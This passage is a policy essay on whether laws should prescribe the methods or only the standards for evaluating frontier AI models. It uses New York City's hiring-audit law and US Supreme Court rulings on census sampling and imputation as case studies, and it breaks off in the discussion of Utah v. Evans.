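# Should laws fix the methods used to evaluate frontier AI, or only the standards those methods must meet?

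## What a law can fix when it requires a model to be tested

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone attacks its safeguards. A growing number of laws and bills require evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators often identify by the computing power used to train them. Such a law can name the testing procedure, or it can state what any procedure must achieve and let a regulator, an auditor or the developer choose one. The problem is older than AI. Americans have fought for decades over which statistical methods their census may use, and regulators of car exhaust, medicines and hiring tests have had to decide how much of a measurement to write into law.

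### From a task to a judgment about risk

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. Evaluators can't try this on real companies, so they build substitute tasks, such as forty small practice networks, each with a planted weakness and a file hidden behind it. They then choose the test set-up, which is the tools, prompts, time and software the model gets. A model with attack software and a day to work can score far higher than the same model in a chat window. The evaluators must also decide whether to switch off the developer's safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack a network may still be capable of doing so.

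A model can behave differently on each run, so the number of attempts also affects the test result. If a model solves a given task 5% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Scoring takes some judgment, even though the model either returns the contents of the file or doesn't. Someone has to decide whether partial progress counts and how to treat a model that reached the file through a mistake in the practice network. Inferring risk from the score is much less certain, and two experts can agree on every number in the test but disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The practice network may lack the defenders that real networks have, real attackers bring their own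 skills, and a model that solves nothing today may solve a good deal once somebody writes it a better prompt.

### Duty, method, standard and threshold

Legislators can intervene in this process at four points. Sample clauses for the network test make the difference plain:

- A duty to test: "A developer shall test each frontier model for the ability to attack computer networks before releasing it."
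- A method: "The tester shall run the forty tasks in the annex ten times each, with the listed software, and shall count a task as solved if any run returns the hidden file."
- A standard: "The test shall have at least a 95% chance of revealing any task that the model can solve one time in twenty."
- A safety threshold: "A developer shall not release a model that solves ten or more of the forty tasks."

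The standard leaves the tester free. Plain repetition would meet it with 59 attempts per task, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A tester with a cleverer design might get there with fewer, and would need nobody's permission to switch. (The sample method fails the sample standard, incidentally: ten attempts reveal such a task only 40% of the time.)

How strict a threshold is depends partly on the test method. A model that solves each of the forty tasks 5% of the time will solve about two of them and pass if it gets one attempt per task, but it will solve about sixteen and fail if it gets ten. If a legislature fixes the threshold and leaves the method open, it therefore gives whoever picks the method much of the control over how strict the threshold is.

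Existing regimes combine these elements in different ways. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation, the system used for new medicines, as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto what the firm does next. It contrasts this with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report certain test results but gave no one a veto. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) separates performance requirements, validation methods and acceptable levels of risk. It uses "standard" for the whole technical document that contains all three, while this report uses the word only for what a method must achieve.

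### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring software, for example, fixes one of these elements and leaves others open. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year and the employer has posted a summary. The audit must include a test for disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group. The test must cover the sex, race and ethnicity categories on a federal reporting form, but the law gives no formula for it.

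The formula came from the agency that enforces the law, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first computes each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. Some of the figures in the rule's own example run as follows:

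| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the last row, the tool picked seven of the 17 women who applied, for a ratio of 0.79. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had picked eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may also leave this row's ratio out, because the audit rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

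New York fixed the duty to audit and much of the method, but set no threshold for the results. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action from employers whatever the audit finds, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city also said almost nothing about how reliable an audit must be. The guidance sets no requirement for statistical significance. It also sets none for test data, the invented or borrowed data that auditors may use when an employer has too few real applicants, and gives the reason as "flexibility and development of best practices".

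For tools that give each candidate a score, the department first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. After public comment, it switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that either version can miss a large difference. In their first example, two groups both have an average and median of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 5 in the first group and 15 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But an employer who interviews only people scoring above 60 would take about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 0.09.

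The same thing happens outside textbook distributions, though less dramatically. Filippi and colleagues examined ten scoring models that a recruitment company had applied to about 77,000 candidates, with a real cut-off of 50 points out of 100. In three of twenty combinations of model and protected trait, the model broke the four-fifths rule at the real cut-off but not under the median test. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, and they propose their own metrics, including one that averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, but their arithmetic is easy to check and supports their finding.

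The bare statute comes close to a standard-only law, requiring only a test for disparate impact, by whatever means. A fuller version might have required each audit to have a 95% chance of detecting any group that passes the employer's actual cut-off at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. No auditor could have met that standard with only seventeen applicants, or by comparing how many people in each group score above the median when the employer interviews only the top tenth. However, someone at the city would have had to judge each auditor's statistical argument, and different employers' audits would have been harder to compare.

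The compliance record suggests that the city would have struggled with that job. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output decides the matter alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Unbiased tools could explain that, but so could selective publication. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors reported clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A posted ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit, and employers may consider the city's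 fine of at most $1,500 a day cheap by comparison.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of audits, 116 published up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which does not contradict the earlier figure because that one counted single ratios rather than audits. Auditors had trouble even with the formula. Dividing by the highest rate can never give more than 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The results were worse where the department had left the method open. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. And 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, enough in many cases to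 move a ratio across the 0.8 line.

Officials missed most of the potential problems in companies' posted audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the department checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. A prescribed formula should make audits easier to check, but in New York it wasn't enough to ensure that officials caught the problems. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules still leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

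### Where in the law a method can sit

The New York formula is in a regulation, one of several places it could have been put. A constitution is the hardest of these to change. Amending the US Constitution ordinarily takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Constitutions also seldom mention measurement, though the US census clause does. A statute is easier to change because it takes a majority in each chamber and usually an executive's signature, but legislatures rarely return to a technical subject they think they have dealt with.

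A regulation is easier to change than a statute. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, responds and adopts a final text. New York's department published its first draft in September 2022 and its final rule in April 2023, and replaced the average with the median between the two. Federal agencies often need years for the same steps. An agency that can revise a rule also may not do so. The rule on the City of New York's website still bears only its 2023 adoption date and still uses the median.

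Officials can issue orders and guidance even faster. In a question-and-answer document dated six days before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, the department told employers that auditors may not use imputed race or sex data, meaning values inferred to fill gaps. Such documents need no public hearing. A successor can also withdraw alone anything an official can issue alone. President Trump replaced President Biden's executive order in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it.

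Legislators can also refer to a technical standard, a document that a committee of specialists and companies writes and revises. American federal regulations adopt a dated edition, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. If a law instead refers to current best practice, its requirements change without any official step, but the committee or the profession is then in effect writing the law. Finally, a law can rely on a company's own testing protocol, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes unless the law makes it publish the protocol and follow it.

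A law can combine these levels. For instance, a statute might impose the duty to test and set the standard, and order an agency to name a method and review it every year.

### Specific rules and broad principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how precise legal requirements for frontier AI should be, an old question in legal theory. Its example of a principle is that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and its example of a rule is a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities according to a named protocol. Rules make developers' obligations clear and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behavior would serve the goal, but they leave developers less certain of what is required and cost more to enforce.

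A law can be precise or vague whether it fixes a method or a standard. The sample standard above, which sets figures of 95% and one in twenty, is as precise as any method, and a method clause can be as vague as "appropriate testing".

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes an economic version of the argument in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, which uses "standard" for what Schuett and colleagues call a principle. Officials work out the content of a rule once, in advance, but work out the content of a principle each time they apply it. A rule therefore makes more sense when many similar cases will come up. By that reasoning, a fixed formula is a good fit for hiring software, which thousands of employers use in roughly the same way, but a poor fit for frontier models, which come from a small number of developers and differ from one generation to the next.

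Advocates of performance-based regulation want the regulator to specify the outcome and let firms choose how to achieve it. Governments have become more receptive to this approach for AI. Yoo cites Australia's Productivity Commission, which advised in 2024 that the state should regulate outcomes where it can, because technology-specific rules go out of date quickly. Yoo also cites the British Treasury, which complained in 2025 that regulators use detailed rules to shield themselves from criticism. But someone has to measure the outcome. A building code can require a door to hold back fire for an hour and leave the material to the manufacturer, but only because a furnace test exists. When the law regulates the test itself, the regulator needs another way to tell whether the test works.

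Medicine has had a long time to build that up. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators largely know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established statistical models for them. For frontier AI, the two writers see deep uncertainty about what the harms even are. The 95% in my sample standard, for example, refers to success on practice networks, and nobody knows how closely that tracks break-ins at real companies.

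Schuett and colleagues favor principles for now. They advise policymakers to start with broad requirements, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers meet them, build up the state's expertise quickly, and move toward rules as knowledge improves. They also list the assumptions behind this advice and concede that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. One assumption is that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. New York's experience casts doubt on this. The department wrote a detailed rule that was flawed but usable, then missed most of the potential problems when it assessed audits against that rule. A frontier regulator would presumably have better staff, but its assessments would be much harder than checking arithmetic.

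### Four criteria for comparing the choices

Legitimacy concerns who chose the method and whether the people it affects had a say. A choice is more legitimate when officials who answer to voters made it openly, after hearing objections. The department switched from average to median scores after publishing a draft and holding a public hearing, and it held a second hearing on the new version before adopting it. The ban on imputed data, by contrast, came in a guidance document. Technical choices can decide who wins and who loses, so it matters that someone can hold whoever makes them to account.

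Gaming means improving a test result without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. A developer that knows the forty tasks in advance can train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. A standard that leaves the method open lets a developer look for a lenient method or auditor instead. Withholding a bad result is also gaming.

Methodological progress depends on how soon and how easily testers can adopt a better method once one exists. The opposite is lock-in, where the law keeps requiring a method after it has stopped being useful. But scores from different methods are hard to compare, so a regulator needs some continuity to tell whether models are getting more dangerous.

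Litigation risk is the chance that a lawsuit will overturn or delay a test, or a decision that rests on it. If the method is fixed, a challenger can attack a definite text and the regulator can rely on it, while under an open standard they argue about whether a particular test was good enough. Courts do not always distinguish between methods as a statistician would. The Supreme Court ruled out census sampling for dividing House seats among the states in 1999 but allowed imputation in 2002, although both methods add people whom no census taker has directly counted.

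## The 1999 ruling against sampling in the census

The US Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" of the population every ten years, in whatever manner Congress directs by law. Each state's share of the total determines how many House seats and electoral votes it gets. No census has counted everyone. Census takers miss some people, count others twice, and include some who died before census day or lived somewhere else. Eugene Ericksen, a sociologist at Temple University, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2001 that, by the Census Bureau's figures, the 1990 count missed 8.4 million people and wrongly included 4.4 million, for a net undercount of 4.0 million.

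If the census missed one person in ten in every state, each state would still get the right number of seats. But it misses some groups far more often than others, a pattern known as the differential undercount. The Census Bureau's *Preliminary Estimates Show Improvement in Census 2000 Coverage* (2001) gives these estimates for 1990:

| Group | Net undercount | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
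| Whole population | 1.61% | 0.20 |
| White or other, not Hispanic | 0.68% | 0.22 |
| Black | 4.57% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 4.99% | 0.82 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 2.36% | 1.39 |
| American Indian, on reservations | 12.22% | 5.29 |
| Under 18 | 3.18% | 0.29 |
| Homeowners | 0.04% | 0.21 |
| Renters | 4.51% | 0.43 |

The standard errors arise because the Bureau checked only a sample, and the reservation figure could plausibly be off by ten points either way. Children made up more than half of the net undercount, according to the Census Bureau's *What Do We Know About The Undercount of Children?*. The differences also compound. Ericksen told the senators that, on net, the 1990 census had missed nearly 8% of Black renters in New York City and slightly overcounted white homeowners there.

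### Estimating people nobody counted

The Bureau has two ways to estimate how many people it missed. Demographic analysis estimates the population from official records of births, deaths and migration. It is independent of the census, but it measures immigration poorly and offers little detail below the national level. In dual-system estimation, the Bureau sends a second team of interviewers to a sample of blocks and compares their lists with the census.

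Suppose a neighborhood has N residents, a number nobody knows. The census counts n₁ of them. A separate survey finds n₂, and clerks who compare the names find m people on both lists. If the survey is equally likely to find people whether or not the census counted them, then the census's coverage of the survey's people should match its coverage of the whole neighborhood:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

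Suppose the census counts 900 people in a neighborhood, the survey finds 800, and 720 are on both lists. The census counted 90% of the people in the survey, so its 900 should be about 90% of the neighborhood, which gives an estimated population of 1,000. By that estimate, the census missed 100 people, including 80 the survey found and 20 who were on neither list.

The Bureau then applies the correction to similar people elsewhere. Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained this step with pumpkins in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996). In his example, a quick count of a patch gives 10,000 pumpkins, 1,000 of them in one section. A careful recount of that section gives 1,100, so the whole patch probably holds 11,000. The Bureau calculates a separate correction for each group of people. In 1990 it used more than a thousand groups, one of which was Black women in their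 twenties who owned homes in Detroit or Chicago.

People are hard to count partly because some of them avoid both the census and the survey used to check it. Suppose a neighborhood has 1,000 residents, and the survey reaches 82% of the 900 people the census counted (738) but only half of the 100 it missed (50). The formula gives 900 × 788 / 738, or 961, so it detects only 61 of the 100 missing people. Freedman, Stark and Wachter (2001), in *A probability model for census adjustment*, call this problem correlation bias. Wachter and Freedman (2000), in *The Fifth Cell*, estimated that 3 million people were missing from both the 1990 census and the adjusted figures.

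Matching errors, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If the clerks overlook 20 of the 720 true matches because of a misspelled name or a wrong address, the formula gives 900 × 800 / 700, or 1,029. A matching error of less than 3% has raised the estimated undercount from 100 people to 129. Undetected duplicates in the census also raise the estimate. If 30 of the 900 census records are second copies, n₁ should be 870 and the estimate should be 967, but a survey that misses the copies still gives 1,000.

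The final step adds another error. Applying one correction to a whole group assumes that the census finds that group's members equally well everywhere, but renters in one city may be much easier to reach than renters in another.

### The refusal to adjust the 1990 census

In 1987 the Bureau's director decided to adjust the 1990 census by this method. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, overruled the decision within months. New York City and others sued, and the department agreed to reconsider. In July 1991 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher again refused to adjust the census, against the director's recommendation.

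Mosbacher accepted that adjustment might improve the national total, but he was not confident that it would improve distributive accuracy, meaning the accuracy of each place's share of that total. If the census missed ten million people and the Bureau added all ten million to one state, the national total would be right but the shares would be badly wrong. He also worried about politics, because small changes in the procedure could move House seats, and officials could work out which seats before they settled on a procedure.

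The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld Mosbacher's decision not to adjust the census in 1996. Rehnquist reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress almost unlimited discretion over the census and that Congress had passed this discretion to the Secretary. The decision therefore needed only a reasonable relationship to counting the population. The Court deferred to Mosbacher because the decision was his to make, not because of his expertise (he had said he was no statistician), so it didn't matter that he had overruled the director. By the same logic, a Secretary who chose to adjust would have had a good deal of protection, unless the Constitution or a statute prohibited it. The Court expressly left both possibilities open.

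Mosbacher's caution about the statistics looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. Kenneth Wachter, a Berkeley demographer, told the 2001 U.S. Senate hearing that the Bureau had wanted to add 5.3 million people to the 1990 count. The Bureau first estimated that 1.7 million of them resulted from processing errors, and later raised that figure to 3.0 million. Wachter and David Freedman, a Berkeley statistician, put it at 3.6 million.

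### The plan for 2000

The 1990 census was less accurate than the 1980 census, the first such decline since the Census Bureau began measuring undercounts in 1940. Congress responded by ordering a study from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up three panels. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), all three recommended using a large quality-check survey to correct the 2000 count. Two of the panels concluded that the Bureau could not otherwise reduce the differential undercount to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost.

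The Bureau planned to use sampling in two ways. The first was to follow up with the third of households that it expected not to mail back their forms. In earlier censuses, interviewers had tried to visit every household that didn't respond. In 2000 they would visit a random selection, large enough to bring coverage up to 90% of the homes in each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. If 800 of a tract's 1,000 homes answered by mail, interviewers would visit 100 of the other 200 and use the results to estimate the last 100. If only 400 answered, they would visit 500 of the other 600.

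The second use of sampling was the survey the panels had recommended, which the Bureau called Integrated Coverage Measurement. Interviewers would visit about 750,000 homes on 25,000 randomly chosen blocks, and the Bureau would use dual-system estimation to correct the census itself. It would calculate the corrections separately for each state, whereas under the 1990 proposal, interviews in one state would have affected another state's total.

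Congress passed a bill in 1997 to ban this use of sampling, but President Clinton vetoed it. Congress instead passed a law that let anyone harmed by the plan sue before the census began, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. Four counties and residents of 13 states sued, and so did the House of Representatives. An Indiana resident could sue because an expert had projected that the state was virtually certain to lose a House seat under the plan.

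### Section 195 and the 5–4 decision

The case depended on the meaning of one sentence in the Census Act, section 195 of title 13 of the US Code. It provides that "[e]xcept for the determination of population for purposes of apportionment" of House seats among the states, the Secretary "shall, if he considers it feasible," authorize sampling. The original 1957 version used "may" instead of "shall", so it permitted sampling for every purpose except apportionment. Congress changed "may" to "shall" in 1976, which made the sentence ambiguous.

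The exception in section 195 could either leave the Secretary free to use sampling or forbid him to use it. "Except on Sundays, the shop shall open at nine" leaves the owner free to open at nine on a Sunday, but "Except for the papers on the director's desk, the cleaner shall throw everything out" forbids the cleaner to throw out those papers. Section 141(a), which Congress also rewrote in 1976, complicates the question because it now lets the Secretary take the census in the form he chooses, "including the use of sampling procedures and special surveys".

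Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, conceded that the "except/shall" wording alone could support both readings, so she relied on history to choose between them. The laws governing every census from 1810 to 1950 required census takers to visit each home, and when Congress first allowed sampling in 1957, it excluded apportionment. The Bureau declared in 1980 that the Act ruled out sampling for that purpose, and the executive branch changed its position only in 1994. On this view, section 141(a) authorizes sampling in the census generally, and section 195 prohibits it for apportionment. O'Connor and two of the other justices added that nobody in the 1976 debates had mentioned such a large change.

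Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, read section 141(a) as unlimited permission to use sampling and section 195 as a duty to use it, with an exception that removed the duty but did not prohibit sampling. He argued that the majority's reading gave Congress's addition to section 141(a) no effect, and he cited a Senate report that said the addition was meant to encourage sampling in the decennial census.

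Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, thought that section 195 forbade sampling only as a substitute for a headcount. He argued that Congress in 1957 had in mind the long questionnaire sent to one household in twenty, whereas the quality-check survey would supplement a full count. He also pointed out that the Bureau had long used imputation to fill in data for homes whose occupants it could learn nothing about, a practice the Court upheld in *Utah v. Evans* in 2002. O'Connor answered that the Bureau has not determined the population until it finishes adjusting the count, so even supplementary sampling is part of determining it.

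The majority did not decide whether the Constitution allows sampling. Justice Antonin Scalia and three others in the majority doubted that it does, because dictionaries of the founding era define enumeration as counting things one by one. The four dissenters thought the Constitution's wording rules out guesswork and leaves the method to Congress. O'Connor took neither side. Congress could therefore repeal the ban by ordinary statute, but the repeal might not survive in court.

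The rulings of 1996 and 1999 both left the census unadjusted, but the first left the choice of method to whoever was Secretary of Commerce, while the second held that Congress had already made it. The specific clause at issue in 1999 split the Court, largely because Congress had drafted it badly, even though the Court had ruled unanimously on the broad grant of power in 1996. The bill that Clinton vetoed would have removed the doubt by barring any "sampling or any other statistical procedure" from the apportionment count.

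### The Bureau declines to adjust

The ruling covered only the division of House seats among the states. For other purposes, section 195 still required sampling where feasible. The Bureau therefore produced the state totals in the traditional way and tried adjustment where the law allowed it. It ran a reduced survey of 314,000 homes, the Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation, which it could use to correct the figures that states rely on to draw election districts.

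The Census Bureau published its criteria in June 2000, before it had the results. They were how well the survey had run, whether the results fitted past patterns and demographic analysis, and several statistical measures of quality. On March 1, 2001, a committee of the Bureau's senior career staff said in the *Report of Tabulations of Population to States and Localities* (2001) that it could not conclude that the adjusted figures were more accurate. Most of the evidence favored them, but the survey put the population at 284.7 million, 3.3 million above the census count of 281.4 million, while demographic analysis put it at 279.6 million, 1.8 million below the count. The states had to have their figures by April 1, which left no time to find out why the estimates disagreed. The committee thought further research would probably vindicate adjustment.

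In October the Census Bureau's *Report of the Executive Steering Committee for Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation Policy* (2001) instead concluded that the survey had overstated the net undercount by at least 3 million people. The survey had failed to detect a large number of people whom the census had wrongly included, many of them duplicates. Researchers found the duplicates by using computers to match names across the whole country, which the Bureau had never been able to do before.

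The final revision came two years later, in the Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003). It changed the estimated error from a net undercount of 1.18% of the household population (about 3.3 million people) to a net overcount of 0.49% (about 1.3 million people). Demographic analysis, which the Bureau had also revised by then, showed a net undercount of 0.12%.

Even the revised survey results depended heavily on assumptions. The Bureau had corrected them for correlation bias using the ratio of men to women in demographic analysis. Without this correction, the overall overcount would have been 1.12%, and a 1.84% undercount of Black residents would have become a 0.53% overcount. The correction was small for Hispanic residents, whose estimated undercount was 0.71%. If they were as likely as Black residents to be missing from both counts, their undercount would be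 3.17%. The survey also found no significant undercount of children under ten, although demographic analysis, which rests on good birth records for that age group, showed a 2.56% undercount. The Bureau decided not to use the results even for its annual population estimates.

### Whether the law locked in a worse method

Freedman and Wachter had been skeptical of adjustment for years. Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1993) argued that it may be accurate enough to help when the undercount is large, but could easily make the data worse when the undercount is small. At the Senate hearing, months before the Bureau reported the duplicates, the two said they suspected that the survey had trouble detecting duplicates. They also stressed that census figures are used to divide seats and money among places. An adjustment that finds the right number of missing Hispanic residents does no good if it puts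 them in the wrong states. Wachter later summed up the issue as "shares not counts", according to *Why Not Adjust the U.S. Census?* (2008), a seminar account published by the Population Reference Bureau, a research organization.

Ericksen took the other side at the hearing. He argued that a small net undercount can hide many errors that cancel nationally but not locally, and by the Bureau's own figures at that point, the 2000 census contained at least 9.5 million errors. He thought statistical correction would remove the remaining racial differences. His state estimates were less helpful to his case on House seats, because all but ten states were within half a percentage point of the national undercount. Both men had long been involved in the fight. Ericksen had advised plaintiffs who sued to force an adjustment, and Wachter had advised the Commerce Department and testified in census cases.

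The claim that the law locked in a worse method fails for the 2000 census, at least for the quality-check survey. The Bureau had to deliver state totals within nine months of census day, but it took eighteen months to discover the scale of the duplicates. If one justice had voted differently, House seats would probably have been allocated using an adjustment with much the same flaw. The survey originally planned was more than twice as large, but a bigger sample doesn't help interviewers recognize a duplicate whose other copy is in another state.

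The claim is stronger for the other half of the plan, sampling the households that don't respond, because that doesn't require matching names or assuming that two counts are independent. In the tract where interviewers visit 100 of the 200 homes that didn't respond, if the number of people per home has a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate for the unvisited homes would typically be off by about 21 people. Across a state with a thousand such tracts, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 670 people in a population of roughly 2.5 million. That could decide a seat only if two states were almost tied for it. The main cost of the ban here is the money that sampling would have saved.

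The 2020 census makes the ban harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because it miscounted some groups even though the national total was accurate. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* gives a national net undercount of 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Census Accuracy* (2024) shows a long improvement from about 5% in 1940. But The Washington Times (2022) reported net undercounts of 3.3% for Black residents and 4.99% for Hispanic residents, and net overcounts of 1.64% for non-Hispanic white residents and 2.62% for Asian residents. The net undercount of American Indians on reservations was 5.64%. According to Roll Call, the Hispanic undercount fell to about 1.5% in 2010 but was as high in 2020 as in 1990. The Bureau's survey also found significant undercounts in six states, including Texas and Florida, and overcounts in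 eight, including New York and Minnesota.

By Freedman and Wachter's reasoning, larger errors make a stronger case for adjustment, so the right decision could differ between 2000 and 2020. The ban applies to both years. Nobody had to establish whether the 2020 survey was good enough to correct the state totals, because the law had prohibited that correction before the survey took place. But the ban doesn't explain everything, because the Bureau also didn't adjust the 2020 redistricting figures, which section 195 would have allowed.

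### Fixing the method before anyone knows who gains

Scalia granted that a headcount might not be the most accurate way to measure the population, but thought it might be the most accurate "with minimal possibility of partisan manipulation". If Congress could choose among estimation techniques, each supported by respectable experts, the majority party could pick the one that gave it the most seats. Judges would have little means of detecting this, especially if the Bureau no longer produced a plain headcount for comparison.

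In the Bureau's 2003 figures, choosing between two assumptions about Hispanic residents who avoid both counts changes the result by about 2.5 percentage points, or some 870,000 people. The average House district had about 650,000. The Bureau considered both assumptions plausible, and anyone with the data could have calculated how each would affect the apportionment.

A headcount also leaves officials many choices, such as where to advertise and how long interviewers keep knocking on doors. Ericksen told the senators that in 2000 the Bureau stopped collecting data much earlier than in 1990 and had computers fill in about 5.5 million records, up from about 2.1 million. He also said that a program in which local governments helped add missing addresses had worked better in some areas than in others. A partisan official could exploit any of this, but would have less reason to try, because the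 effect on seats is harder to predict when interviewers stop a week early than when a statistician changes a formula.

Scalia's argument supports choosing a method in advance, but that method need not be a headcount. Congress could have written a complete dual-system procedure into law, specifying the population groups, the matching rules and how to treat people missing from both counts. This would have stopped any Secretary from adjusting the formula after seeing the results, but the Bureau would also have needed a new statute to respond to the duplicates it found in 2001.

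In 2000 the Bureau compromised by leaving open whether to adjust but publishing its criteria for deciding before it had the data. The criteria seem to have influenced the decision somewhat, since the Bureau's committee recommended against an adjustment that many people expected it to support. Los Angeles, which shared that expectation, had even sued over a change in who would decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census 2000* (2001). A Clinton administration rule had given the decision to the Bureau, and the new administration's Secretary took it back within weeks of the inauguration, which would have been much harder if the rule had been a statute. He then followed the committee's advice, so it is unknown what he would have done if it had recommended adjustment.

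Fixing a method early is also less useful if the people choosing it already know whom it will favor. By the late 1990s both parties expected adjustment to help Democrats, because the census tends to miss renters and minorities in cities. PRB's *Politics and Science in Census Taking* describes the recent disputes as partisan, unlike the regional fight that followed the 1920 census. Congress was in a better position in 1976, when sampling was not yet a party issue and no member objected to the new wording. Developers of frontier AI can run candidate tests on their own models, so a legislature would likewise do best to choose a test before they know which version they would pass.

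## The 2002 ruling that allowed imputation

Three years after the Supreme Court held that section 195 bars sampling in the apportionment count, Utah asked it to bar imputation too. The Census Bureau had used imputation in 2000 for addresses it couldn't resolve, which added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the national total. Imputation raised North Carolina's population by 0.4% but Utah's by 0.2%, and both sides agreed that this difference moved one House seat from Utah to North Carolina. Utah missed the seat by 856 residents, according to Dwyer's 2004 note *Utah v. Evans* in the Pepperdine Law Review. If imputation had raised Utah's count at North Carolina's rate, Utah would have gained roughly 4,500 more people.

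### How the Bureau filled in an address

The Bureau used hot-deck imputation, which fills in a missing figure by borrowing one from the current census. A cold-deck method would borrow from an earlier census. The justices described the procedure in *Utah v. Evans* (2002), available on FindLaw. When no one at an address returns the form, interviewers try up to six times to reach someone there by phone or in person.

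Suppose the Bureau learns that a single-family house at 14 Elm Street is occupied but not how many people live there. It looks for a donor, the closest address of the same type where nobody mailed back a form but an interviewer got an answer. The household next door at number 16 mailed back its form, so it can't be the donor. The household at number 22 didn't, and an interviewer found three people there, so the Bureau records three people at number 14. It presumably restricts donors in this way because households that ignore the form resemble each other more than they resemble households that return it.

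The Bureau sometimes does not know whether a house is occupied, or even whether the address is a home rather than an office or a vacant lot. It then copies that information from the donor too, so if the donor is an empty house, the Bureau records nobody. After all the visits in 2000, it still could not classify about 0.4% of addresses as occupied, vacant or nonexistent. It also lacked a household size for about 0.2% of the addresses it had classified as occupied.

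### Counting the gaps as zero

Without imputation, the Bureau would have counted nobody at the unresolved addresses, which is also an assumption and is wrong for every occupied house. If 100 unresolved addresses contain 180 people, counting nobody would leave the total 180 too low, while imputing 240 people would make it 60 too high. Imputation gives a more accurate total than counting nobody whenever it adds some people but fewer than twice the true number.

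House seats, however, depend on each state's share of the population, and counting zero people at unresolved addresses can make those shares more accurate than imputation does. Suppose the people at these addresses would have added 0.3% to the count in both Utah and North Carolina. Imputation, by adding 0.2% in Utah and 0.4% in North Carolina, would bring each state's total closer to the truth but shift the balance between them toward North Carolina. Counting zero would understate both totals by the same proportion and keep the balance exactly right.

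Justice Sandra Day O'Connor raised this problem in her partial dissent. Nobody had cited a study showing that imputation improved distributive accuracy, and the Bureau admitted that it had designed the process mainly for numerical accuracy. The majority relied on the Bureau's own post-census research, which found that imputation had correctly included people the count would otherwise have missed. That is good evidence about the totals, but it doesn't show that the seat went to the right state.

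### Why five justices did not call it sampling

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, borrowed the government's example of a librarian counting books. The librarian is sampling if she counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten, but not if she counts every book and then uses the thickness of neighboring books to estimate how many would fill the gaps left by borrowed ones.

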